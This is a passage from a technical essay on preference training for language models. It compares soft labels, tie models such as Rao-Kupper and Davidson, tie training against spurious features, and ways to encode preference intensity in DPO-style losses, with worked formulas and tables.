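Both methods push equally hard at the start. When the margin reaches 2.2, conservative DPO no longer pushes the 9–1 pair and pulls the 6–4 pair back, while geometric DPO still pushes both up. At a margin of 5, geometric DPO pushes the 6–4 pair almost four times as hard as the 9–1 pair, because a smaller factor also makes the push fade later. If each pair's margin moved independently, the 6–4 pair would eventually have the larger margin. The weighting therefore works as intended only if training stops reasonably early.

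They don't match p exactly because predicting preferences and writing good responses are different goals. They simulate a choice among 100 actions arranged along a line of steadily rising reward, with training data clustered around a low-reward region and a high-reward one. Conservative DPO fits the preferences accurately, but the model's most probable action is in the low-reward cluster. They count this against conservative DPO because language models often generate text by picking the most probable continuation. DPO and geometric DPO shift probability towards high rewards.

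The example is a weaker objection than it seems. The simulation computes each policy by multiplying the data's distribution by the exponential of the reward, which gives the ideal policy for a beta of 1. If conservative DPO recovers the right rewards, the resulting policy is the compromise between reward and closeness to the data set by that choice of beta. A developer who wants more reward can lower beta, and 6–4 and 9–1 pairs will still have different targets. Experiments are needed to tell whether one method trains better language models.

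### Where soft labels come from

Votes are the most direct source of each probability, but they are costly and coarse. Three judges can produce only four different shares, and a unanimous vote again makes the target infinite. A standard statistical correction adds one imaginary vote to each side, so a 3–0 vote gives a probability of 0.8 and a 10–0 vote gives 0.92.

Language models are cheaper judges than people. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, list three ways to get a probability from one: asking for a verdict many times and averaging the answers, asking for a number, or reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens for each verdict. For one of their datasets, they queried a GPT model ten times per pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* describes the third method. A prompt shows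 Google's PaLM 2-L model both responses and ends with a phrase such as "The more preferable output is:". The label is the probability of "(1)" divided by the combined probability of "(1)" and "(2)". Because language models often favour a response for its position, the procedure repeats the question with the order reversed and averages the two results.

Applying the logistic function to the difference between a reward model's two scores also gives a soft label. A related approach, distillation, trains the language model to reproduce that difference as its own margin. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) develops this idea and a pessimistic version for cases where the reward model may be wrong. The pessimistic version is equivalent to adding another divergence penalty to the loss.

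### Whether the numbers deserve trust

Critics can reply that a soft label is only as accurate as its source. A source is well calibrated if, among the pairs it labels 0.7, judges pick the first response about 70% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, includes a short program for testing a reward model this way. The program sorts pairs into ten bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of wins. The test needs individual human verdicts, since majority labels would make an overconfident model look well calibrated. It also needs pairs whose order doesn't depend on which response won.

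There is good reason to expect language-model judges to fail such a test. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO makes a model's output probabilities overconfident, because the loss depends only on relative improvement over the reference model. The token probabilities of a judge trained with DPO may therefore be too close to 0 or 1. PaLM 2-L gave most pairs in popular preference datasets a label between 0.95 and 1, so the geometric DPO researchers had to build more closely matched pairs to get a wider spread. The high labels could mean either that the original pairs were clear-cut or that the judge was overconfident.

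Token probabilities may also fail to measure how divided people are. A judge model can give one response nearly all the probability, and so choose it every time, even when people split 6–4 on the pair. Averaging over both orders can mislead too. If the judge gives a response 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, the average is 0.5, which looks like an evenly divided public but reflects only the judge's sensitivity to position. Reward models trained on majority votes also produce inflated probabilities.

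Conservative DPO is especially sensitive to overconfidence near 1. If the true probability is 0.95 and the judge reports 0.99, the target margin rises from 2.9 to 4.6. An equal error near an even split, 0.54 instead of 0.50, raises it by only 0.16. In soft-label IPO, either error moves the target by 0.04. Developers who doubt their judge thus have a reason to prefer IPO, although it distinguishes less between likely and near-certain wins.

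Overconfidence is easiest to correct when it is uniform. Suppose responses labelled 0.99 win only 90% of the time. Dividing the judge's log-odds by about 2.1 corrects those labels and turns a label of 0.9 into 0.74. In conservative DPO, leaving the labels uncorrected has the same effect on the ideal model as using a beta 2.1 times too small, so a developer who tunes beta may fix much of the problem by accident. No single adjustment can correct a judge that is overconfident about some topics and underconfident about others.

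Kim and colleagues build uncertainty about the label into the training loss. Their method, DPO-PRO, which they published in October 2025, takes the soft label p and considers all probabilities within a certain distance of it. It then trains on whichever of them makes the current model's loss highest. The distance is √(ρ p(1 − p)), where ρ sets how much distrust to allow. Except where this would take the probability below 0 or above 1, the result is the conservative DPO loss plus a penalty on the size of the margin:

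extra penalty = √(ρ p(1 − p)) × |m|

The penalty is strongest for evenly split pairs and weakens as p approaches 0 or 1. With ρ at 0.1, the highest value tested, the target for a 9–1 vote falls from 2.2 to 1.4. The target for a 6–4 vote falls to zero because an even split lies within the allowed distance. Training on that pair then only keeps the model near the reference ratio. With ρ at 0.008, the 6–4 target is 0.23.

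A hard label receives no extra penalty, because when p is 1, p(1 − p) is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO, with its infinite target. Kim and colleagues accept this because a single verdict gives almost no basis for estimating p, so their method treats the verdict as the truth. They suggest that developers who still want a penalty replace 1 with 1 − ε, but every pair then gets the same coefficient. The method can use doubt only if the label records it, so it cannot identify which hard labels were close calls.

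It also only partly protects against an overconfident judge. With ρ at 0.1, the target for a label of 0.999 falls from 6.9 to 4.5, which is still twice the uncorrected target for a 9–1 vote.

Soft labels can be more accurate than hard labels even when they are poorly calibrated. When a model fits each pair separately, a random judge's hard label acts as a soft label of exactly 0 or 1, with an expected squared error of 0.24 for a pair that judges split 6–4 and 0.09 for one they split 9–1. The best judge that Li and colleagues trained had an average squared error of 0.076 when predicting a language model's simulated votes. An estimator with that error on every pair would be more accurate than a single verdict unless the true probability of the more popular choice was above about 92%. Hard labels can do better when the model pools many similar pairs, because pooling averages out the random variation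 in individual judges' verdicts but not a judge model's consistent bias, such as a preference for concise answers.

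## The case for recording equally good responses as ties

Most rating forms make judges name a winner even when they find two answers equally good. The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper objected to this practice in 1967, writing that a model without ties is "not making full use of the information contained in the no-preference class" (quoted in Chen, Yang and colleagues).

Judges call ties more often when two responses are close in quality, so a tie is evidence that the gap is small. To use that evidence, a training method needs a formula linking the gap to the probability of a tie.

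### Two formulas for a tie

Rao and Kupper start from perception. In their model, a judge perceives the true difference in reward, d, plus some random error. The judge names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α, and otherwise declares a tie. With the error distribution that the Bradley-Terry model implies, the probabilities are:

P(first wins) = σ(d − α)

P(second wins) = σ(−d − α)

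P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α), where ν = e^α

The tie parameter ν sets how readily judges call ties. At ν = 1, the threshold is zero and the formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model. At ν = 3, the threshold is about 1.1, and two equally good responses tie half the time.

Roger Davidson's model, published in 1970, starts from a rule about choice that the psychologist Duncan Luce had proposed. Luce's choice axiom requires the ratio of wins to losses to depend only on the strengths of the two options, which here means that the ratio must equal e^d. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. Davidson keeps it and adds a requirement that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. With δ as the tie parameter, this gives:

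P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2δ e^(−d/2))

P(second wins) = e^(−d) · P(first wins)

P(tie) = 2δ e^(−d/2) · P(first wins)

Setting δ to 0 recovers the Bradley-Terry model, and setting it to 1 makes equal responses tie half the time. For a true margin of 1.0, the three models predict:

| Model | First wins | Tie | Second wins | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.731 | none | 0.269 | 2.72 |
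| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 4.35 |
| Davidson, δ = 1 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 2.72 |

In the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, the probability of a tie falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.11 at a margin of 3 and 0.02 at a margin of 5, so a single tie makes a large margin much less plausible.

### What a model learns when ties go missing

Suppose that judges follow the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, the true margin is 1.0 in favor of the first response, and a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to their verdicts. If the developer settles each tie by tossing a coin, the first response wins 68.3% of the time, which is the 47.5% it wins outright plus half of the 41.5% that are ties. The fitted margin is then 0.77, which is too small. If the developer deletes the ties, 4.35 wins remain for every loss, and the fitted margin is 1.47, which is too large.

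| True margin | Rao-Kupper, ties split by coin | Rao-Kupper, ties deleted | Davidson, ties split by coin | Davidson, ties deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.54 | 3.98 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Under Davidson's model, deleting ties does not distort the margin, because Luce's axiom fixes the ratio of wins to losses. Whether deletion distorts the data therefore depends on which of the two formulas better describes how real judges behave.

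Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyse the coin-toss case, because they think it describes ordinary preference data. Their judges follow the Rao-Kupper model, but the form forces them to choose, so they pick at random whenever they would have called a tie. The margin that a Bradley-Terry model learns is then

d + log( (2ν + (1 + ν²) e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν e^(−d)) )

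The added term always moves the margin towards zero, by at most log((1 + ν²) / 2ν), which is 0.51 when ν is 3. Liu and colleagues argue that even a bounded error matters, since most margins are small. They cite an earlier experiment in which ten reward models scored Anthropic's comparison data. For 83.6% of the pairs, the average margin lay between −0.6 and 2.94. In one pair, which had an average margin of 0.003, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for.

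Each learned margin corresponds to exactly one true margin, so the bias can be corrected even when the training data contains no ties. But the correction needs a value for ν, and forced choices reveal little about how often judges would have preferred to call a tie.

The bias also depends heavily on the assumption that judges who would have called a tie toss a coin when forced to choose. In Rao and Kupper's account, a judge below the threshold still has a faint impression, and one who follows it will pick the first response with probability σ(d). This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, so the fitted margin is the true 1.0. The two accounts differ only modestly at this margin. Judges who would have called a tie pick the better response 62% of the time if they follow faint impressions and 50% if they toss a coin. An experiment could show which they do by letting people call ties and then asking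 them to choose anyway. Liu and colleagues describe this two-step procedure as part of their derivation, but they had no ties from human judges.

The value of a tie button depends on whether judges without one toss a coin or follow faint impressions. For two equally good responses and ν = 3, coin tossing doubles the number of judgements needed to estimate the margin with a given precision, compared with offering a tie option. If judges follow faint impressions, they need only about an eighth more.

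Even where the bias exists, a developer may be able to remove much of it by tuning beta. Splitting ties by coin flip multiplies the margins in the Rao-Kupper columns by 0.75 to 0.85 and halves every margin in the Davidson column. A smaller beta would compensate roughly for Rao-Kupper and exactly for Davidson, and the order of the responses never changes. The stronger argument for recording ties is therefore what a model can learn from them directly.

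### Training on a tie

DPO's expression for the reward comes from the penalty for leaving the reference model, not from the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues could therefore keep that expression and replace the formula for the judges. Their first method, DPO-RK, puts the reward margin m in place of d in the Rao-Kupper model. Leaving out a constant, the losses are:

win: −log σ(m − α)

tie: −log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α)

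The loss for a win is the DPO loss shifted by α, so the model must produce a larger margin to reach the same loss. The loss for a tie is what the model would pay if each response had beaten the other once. Raising the margin lowers one half of that loss and increases the other. The resulting push on the margin is

σ(α − m) − σ(α + m)

It is zero when m is 0, negative when m is above 0 and positive when m is below 0, so a tie pulls the margin back towards zero whichever response the model has started to favour.

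The second method, DPO-D, does the same with Davidson's formulas. Because the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, the tie loss is half the sum of the two win losses, plus a constant, and its pull is weaker than in the first method. The table compares the effects of four methods on a pair of equally good responses.

| Margin | DPO, first response recorded as winner | Conservative DPO, soft label 0.5 | DPO-RK, ν = 3 | DPO-D, δ = 1 |
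|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.85 | −0.32 |

As with conservative DPO, a margin of zero keeps the ratio of the two responses at the reference model's value.

DPO-D is closer to older methods than it looks. When δ is 1, the denominator in Davidson's formula is a perfect square, (1 + e^(−m/2))², and the losses simplify to

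win: −2 log σ(m/2)

tie: −log σ(m/2) − log σ(−m/2) − log 2

Halving m has the same effect as halving beta. Apart from the constant log 2, the DPO-D loss at this setting is therefore the ordinary DPO loss with half the beta, on a dataset that lists every win twice and every tie once in each direction. It is also twice the conservative DPO loss with a soft label of 1 for wins and 0.5 for ties. A developer can get the same result without Davidson's model by adding each tie to the data in both orders.

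Under both methods, a pair with a single recorded win still has an infinite target, but several judgements on the same pair can make the target finite. If five judges choose the first response, four call it a tie and one chooses the second, the DPO-RK target is about 1.1.

### Experiments with constructed ties

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on Chinese-to-English and French-to-English translation and on summarising Reddit posts. The translation ties were the near-ties described earlier, chosen using BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The Chinese data had about 16,000 clear pairs and as many near-ties, while the French data had about 800 of each. The summarisation data had human preferences but no obvious ties, so the researchers trained a DPO model on all of it and marked the pair with the smallest reward margin for each prompt as a tie. They set ν to 3 and δ to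 1, assuming that equal responses tie half the time, and did not tune either value.

Adding near-ties as wins had made ordinary DPO worse. When the same pairs were labelled as ties, DPO-RK and DPO-D performed about as well as DPO trained only on clear pairs, and they stayed closer to the reference model. They also performed better than DPO at the same distance from that model. The best scores hardly changed, but staying closer to the reference model helps a developer who wants the benefits of preference training with fewer side effects.

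The researchers then tested whether the trained models could tell ties from clear preferences. They built 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 near-ties from translations the models had not trained on, and classified each pair by its most probable outcome under the Rao-Kupper model. With ν at 3, a pair counts as a tie when its margin is between −0.85 and 0.85. The table gives the results at a beta of 0.1, with margins shown as averages and standard deviations.

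| Training | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, near-ties added as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, near-ties added as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

DPO trained only on clear pairs usually gave one response in a near-tie a win probability close to 1. Its average margin on ties was small only because large positive and negative margins cancelled out. The test favours DPO-RK, which was trained with the same formula the test uses to classify pairs. But a wider threshold would not have helped ordinary DPO much, because its margins were as scattered on near-ties as on clear pairs. Tie detection also worsened at higher betas. At a beta of 1.0, DPO-RK identified 43.5% of ties and DPO trained on clear pairs identified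 13.3%.

The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper adds experiments in which recording ties improved performance itself. Chen and colleagues report gains over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. According to their slides, the mathematics experiment used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved 70.9% of the test problems before preference training. When all eight of the model's sampled answers to a problem were correct, the researchers picked two at random and recorded them as a tie. They attribute the improvement to better preservation of correct answers. This makes sense, because training on clear pairs alone would leave out the problems the model always solves, and nothing would then keep its behaviour on them from changing.

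These are the most convincing ties in the experiments because both answers reach the right result, though one explanation may still be clearer than the other. The new translation ties are more doubtful because they are pairs that different quality metrics ranked in different orders. DPO-RK and DPO-D did better than DPO on every metric, but treating conflicting rankings as ties assumes that the disagreements cancel out.

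### TODO and the effect of the threshold

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed much the same method as DPO-RK in *TODO*. They use Rao and Kupper's formulas for wins and ties, but with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 1.1, which gives two equally good responses only about a 24% chance of tying. Performance changed little for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.8.

The ties came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 often gave both responses in a pair the same score. In one pair, both responses correctly state that Ninette de Valois was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet. Both scored 8.5, but the version of the dataset commonly used for DPO records one as the winner. Guo and colleagues treated pairs with equal scores as ties and built training sets of 20,000 pairs in which ties made up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on each set for three epochs, with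 DPO and with TODO. They then checked how often the models ranked the better response first, both on 1,500 untied pairs from UltraFeedback and on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons from other sources.

TODO was consistently more accurate than DPO on both ranking tests and also did better on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades. The plotted accuracies lie roughly between 70% and 76%, so the gaps are a few percentage points at most. The ranking tests don't measure whether a model recognizes ties. With a threshold of 0.5, a tie is never the most probable outcome, even when the margin is zero.

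Guo and colleagues also found that TODO outperformed DPO on data without ties, which they present as a further strength. This result complicates the case for ties, because without them TODO is DPO with a fixed offset. The loss becomes −log σ(m − 0.5), which gives every win a larger gradient weight, 0.62 instead of 0.50 at the start of training. Some of TODO's advantage on the mixed datasets may come from this offset. Comparing TODO with ties to TODO with the same ties deleted would isolate the contribution of ties better than comparing TODO with DPO.

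### Whether to delete ties

Meta and Alibaba train only on clear preferences, which assumes that a model can learn nothing from a pair without a winner. Geometric DPO in effect treats such pairs the same way, since its factor for an even split is zero. This is reasonable if the goal is only to move the model towards better answers. Neither of two equally good translations is the better choice, so a model that strongly favours one of them has not obviously made a mistake.

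The harm appears when the model favours one of two equally good responses for a bad reason. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) argue that preference training makes models rely on any feature that correlates with quality in the training data, including features such as length or flattery that don't make a response better. They call these features spurious. They prove that, for a simplified model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features, DPO gives spurious features some weight even with unlimited data and no mislabelled pairs.

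The proposed remedy is to add ties to ordinary DPO, either by picking a winner at random or by including each tied pair twice, with a different winner each time. When a pair has a clear winner, the model only has to score it above the loser, which it can do partly on the basis of length. But if a long answer and a short one are tied, the model has to score them equally, and it can do that only by giving length less weight. This works even for features the developer never thought of, as long as some of the tied responses differ in them. Clear pairs are still necessary, because the model can't learn from ties alone which features are good.

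They tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. Price, distance from a convention centre, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, while details such as street number and lobby size did not. In the training data, these irrelevant details were almost perfectly correlated with quality. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel when the test data kept, removed or reversed that correlation. The researchers added 30% ties, with random labels, to the full set of clear pairs.

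| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties saw more data, but that can't explain why one kind of tie helped more than the other. In a separate test on a small neural network with the correlation reversed, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the number of clear pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When a quarter of the data were ties, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs. The hotel task is artificial, with an unusually strong correlation and a small model, so these figures are better evidence of the mechanism than of the likely benefit in a normal pipeline.

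This seems to conflict with the finding that near-ties harm ordinary DPO. In that experiment, the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score always counted as the winner. If such a small lead is mostly chance, the labels were close to random, and random labelling is one of the two options that Thornley and colleagues recommend. Chen and colleagues found that DPO barely increased the margins on these pairs during training, as one would expect if the labels followed no pattern.

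Noise probably explains much of the difference. Random labels and two-way labels give the same average push, but when the margin is already zero, a single random label still pushes it by 0.5 in a random direction, while a two-way label leaves it unchanged. The translation data had one near-tie for every clear pair, so half of the updates would have been largely noise. DPO-D, which amounts to two-way labelling, used the same near-ties without the loss in performance. A developer who wants to keep ties in ordinary DPO should therefore list each one in both directions. The main drawback is a longer dataset.

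Other researchers have proposed different uses for such pairs. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method for teaching a model new facts without teaching it the style of the preferred answers. It adds pairs that differ only in style and always labels the answer in the favoured style as the loser. These pairs are weighted to cancel the style's advantage in the other pairs at the start of training. The paper does not compare this method with random labels. Thornley and colleagues warn that deliberately opposed labels of this general kind can make a model averse to a feature that should not matter, whereas ties stop changing the feature's weight once it reaches zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) addresses the burden of the extra pairs by estimating how much each tie changes a model's reliance on spurious features.

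All these methods assume that ties can be recognised. In the experiments, the ties came from close BLEURT scores, small DPO margins, conflicting metrics, equal GPT-4 scores, correct final answers or a formula for the quality of hotels. None came from people who had read two responses and found them equally good. An automatic metric may give equal scores to two translations when a reader would easily pick the better one, and holding the margin at zero would then suppress a real preference.

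Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no substantial preference dataset included annotated ties, and that annotation guidelines usually exclude them. They suggest that forcing a winner may have made the data fit the Bradley-Terry model more closely. But Guo and colleagues found many ties in the votes people cast on public sites for comparing chatbots. Researchers could use those votes to test whether the ties people declare follow either formula, and whether training on them helps as much as training on constructed ties.

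## The case for measuring how much better a response is

Soft labels and ties don't distinguish the typo in pair A from the dangerous medical advice in pair D, because judges split 9–1 on both pairs. The distinction matters mainly when training can't fix both flaws. The case for measuring intensity rests on the claim that it often can't, because a change that improves a model's answers to some prompts makes its answers to others worse. The developer then needs to know which improvements are worth more.

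Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the problem with two models and three prompts. The first model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The second has better style on the other two prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is better overall by 100 to 0.4.

### Two developers with the same data

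Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that learns only which response is better can always find the best available model, however many comparisons it receives. In their proof, two models differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second writes the better cover letter. Two developers agree on which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers the first model overall, while the other cares more about the cover letter and prefers the second. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

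The argument depends on the assumption that no available model is best on every prompt. If the developers could train a third model that gave both better answers, they would both want it, and comparisons would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum count a model as available if the network can represent it and it stays close enough to the pre-trained model. The penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model can therefore create trade-offs even in a very large network.

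The theorem also assumes that the labels contain no errors and express a single developer's preferences, so there are no choice probabilities to learn from. If judges disagreed more often about trivial differences than about serious ones, win rates might provide some information about how serious a difference is, but the theorem does not cover that case.

The theorem also assumes that every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. Asking the developers whether they would rather have the better medical answer or the better cover letter would immediately distinguish them, and that question is also ordinal. The theorem therefore rules out the usual kind of preference data but not every kind of ranking. In one experiment, Whitfill and Slocum asked people to choose between whole models, which was practical because the models differed on only three prompts, but they estimate that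 choosing between two real chatbots could take a labeller weeks.

### Whether training makes these trade-offs

To show that the problem occurs in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation prompts during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. They conclude that DPO sacrifices some prompts for others without any information about which ones matter.

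The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Every pair starts with a margin of 0, so its loss rises only if the margin becomes negative. The figure therefore means that the trained model's reward margins agreed with 73% of the validation labels. A model can fall short of 100% because improving responses to one prompt made responses to another worse, but also because it generalised badly or some labels were wrong. If judges split 73 to 27 on every pair and each label came from one judge chosen at random, a model that had learned every majority preference would produce the same figure. Stronger evidence would show that training on one group of prompts makes responses to another group worse.

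Developers can also set priorities without asking judges how much better a response is. *Llama 2* reports that Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score for prompts tagged as likely to elicit unsafe responses, and for any response whose safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. This rule puts the medical advice in pair D ahead of the typo in pair A if the safety model recognises the danger, but it can't rank two improvements in helpfulness.

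### Prompts as voters

The two-developer proof doesn't show how much a developer could lose, since the wrong model might be almost as good as the right one. Zhao and colleagues use voting theory to measure the possible loss. They treat each prompt as a voter and each of the model's strategies for answering, such as replying directly or checking its own work, as a candidate. In their account, pre-training supplies the strategies, and preference training only changes which prompts get which strategy. A model that can't tell certain prompts apart must use the same strategy for all of them, just as an election gives every voter the same winner, and this difficulty arises even if all the human judges agree.

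The table puts invented values on their example, described earlier, of a compromise candidate that comes second on each of three prompts.

| Strategy | Values when second place is nearly as good as first | Total | Values when second place is nearly as bad as last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2.0 |
| Compromise | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 |
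| Third strategy | 0, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.0 |

The rankings on each prompt are the same in both cases, so comparisons favour the specialist in both. The specialist is the right choice in the second case, but in the first the compromise would have been 1.35 times as valuable. In voting theory, the distortion is the largest such ratio over all values consistent with the rankings.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The result holds for any pre-trained model and any algorithm that learns from comparisons, as long as the possible prompts far outnumber both the strategies and the internal categories into which the model sorts prompts.

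A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose a model has 100 strategies, and its prompts fall into ten equally large groups that it can't tell apart, each with a different favourite strategy. Whatever the algorithm does, the model will use at least one of the ten favourites no more than a tenth of the time. Suppose also that the group that favours this neglected strategy gains 1 from it and nothing from any other, while the remaining prompts gain about 0.01 from every strategy. The trained model's average gain is then about 0.019 per prompt. Always using the neglected strategy would give 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies, 100 groups and a gain of 0.0001 in place of 0.01, the factor is about 51.

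Zhao and colleagues can choose the values last, to make the algorithm's decision look as bad as possible. Their bound shows that no algorithm is safe against every set of values, but it doesn't show how much a typical training run loses. Suppose two models differ on 1,000 prompts and one of them wins 600. Counting wins picks that model, which is the wrong choice only if the 400 prompts it loses matter, on average, more than 1.5 times as much as the 600 it wins. That is plausible when the model with more wins has better style and the other makes fewer dangerous errors.

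They argue that comparisons do mislead when the task is reasoning. Backtracking, or going back to check or redo a step, helps a model on hard problems but wastes time on easy ones, so it resembles the compromise candidate. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, which shows how comparisons could discourage a useful habit. But because both answers were always correct, the comparisons could not reflect any gain in accuracy from backtracking. Comparisons that included wrong answers might have favoured it.

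### How few numbers would be enough

In theory, a modest amount of cardinal data can remove the worst cases. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) analyse elections in which every voter ranks all m candidates and then answers some questions about how much they value particular candidates. They prove that about log² m questions per voter keep the distortion below a constant, however many candidates there are.

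In their procedure, each voter gives a value for their favourite candidate. A search then finds the lowest-ranked candidate worth at least a chosen fraction of that value. Each question halves the part of the ranking left to search, so searching m candidates takes about log m questions. Repeating the search for about log m different fractions divides the ranking into bands, and every candidate in a band is credited with the value of the lowest one. The guarantee holds even if the answers are wrong by a constant factor. Voters don't have to give values if they can say whether one candidate is at least, for example, four times as good as another, although that version assumes that each voter's values add up to the same total.

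Zhao and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a small amount of cardinal data would be enough. However, the count is per voter, which in their analogy means per prompt. If the unknown constant were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, 100 strategies would require about 44 answers per prompt on top of a complete ranking, compared with 100 answers if every value were requested. With 10,000 strategies, it would take about 177 answers instead of 10,000. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey, reports a conjecture that about log m questions per voter should be enough. The theorem also assumes a single winner, so it applies most directly to a model that must treat all prompts alike. Zhao and colleagues also suggest simpler forms of cardinal data, such as flagging especially poor responses.

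### Putting intensity into the loss

Once a developer has a number for how much better the winner is, the most direct way to use it is as the target margin. Whitfill and Slocum call their version cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO). If w is the worth of the improvement, the loss is

(m − w)²

IPO has the same form but sets w to ½ for every pair. If the improvement is worth 1 in pair A and 3 in pair D, the ideal CDPO model at a beta of 0.5 multiplies the reference model's odds by 7.4 for A and 403 for D. Conservative DPO multiplies both by 81. An earlier method, REBEL, uses the same loss but takes w from a reward model's scores, whereas Whitfill and Slocum want people to supply it.

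Another approach subtracts an offset from the margin:

loss = −log σ(m − offset)

Meta used this loss for the Llama 2 reward models, with a larger offset for a stronger preference. One version had offsets of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades, and another had 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applies the idea to DPO. The loss for a win in DPO-RK has the same form, but with one offset for all pairs. A larger offset means the gradient fades at a larger margin, but the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the offset is not a target margin.

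Amini and colleagues usually set the offset to the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' scores. For summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale, a one-point difference gives an offset of 0 and a six-point difference gives 1.8. In an experiment on film reviews, the scores came from a sentiment classifier and lay between 0 and 2, so the offset could not exceed 0.69. It was negative whenever both reviews expressed the same sentiment. The method therefore required a smaller margin than ordinary DPO for close pairs and only a slightly larger one for clear pairs. Whitfill and Slocum say that this method takes its intensities from a reward model trained on ordinal data, but the summarisation experiment used human ratings.

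A developer can also multiply a pair's loss by a weight. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses weights of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", which on average has the same effect as listing a pair once, twice or three times. Wang and colleagues report that NVIDIA used this loss again for the reward models it trained on HelpSteer3. Some developers instead turn grades into soft labels, for example 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.75 for a slight one. The label then represents the intensity of the preference instead of the probability of choosing a response.

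The simplest way to use intensity is to filter the data, keeping pair D and deleting pair A. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that the usual reason for filtering is that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, including the winner, when the two are very similar. They trained models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs at each of three difficulty levels, and the models trained on pairs with larger score gaps performed better. But training on the clear pairs with DPO and then imitating the winners of the close pairs worked better than deleting the close pairs. So the useful information in a close pair may be that the winner is a good answer, not that it beats the loser.

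How these methods handle trade-offs between pairs matters more than how they treat a single pair. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, t, which is added to the margin on pair D and subtracted from the margin on each typo pair. The last two columns of the table show the value of t that training reaches when D is trained alongside one typo pair or two. A positive value means the medical advice takes priority.

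| Method | Push on a typo pair at the start | Push on D at the start | D against one typo pair | D against two typo pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Conservative DPO, soft labels of 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Soft labels from grades, 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.07 |
| Offsets of 1 and 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.1 | 0.41 |
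| CDPO, worth 1 and 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Filter, D only | 0 | 0.50 | no limit | no limit |

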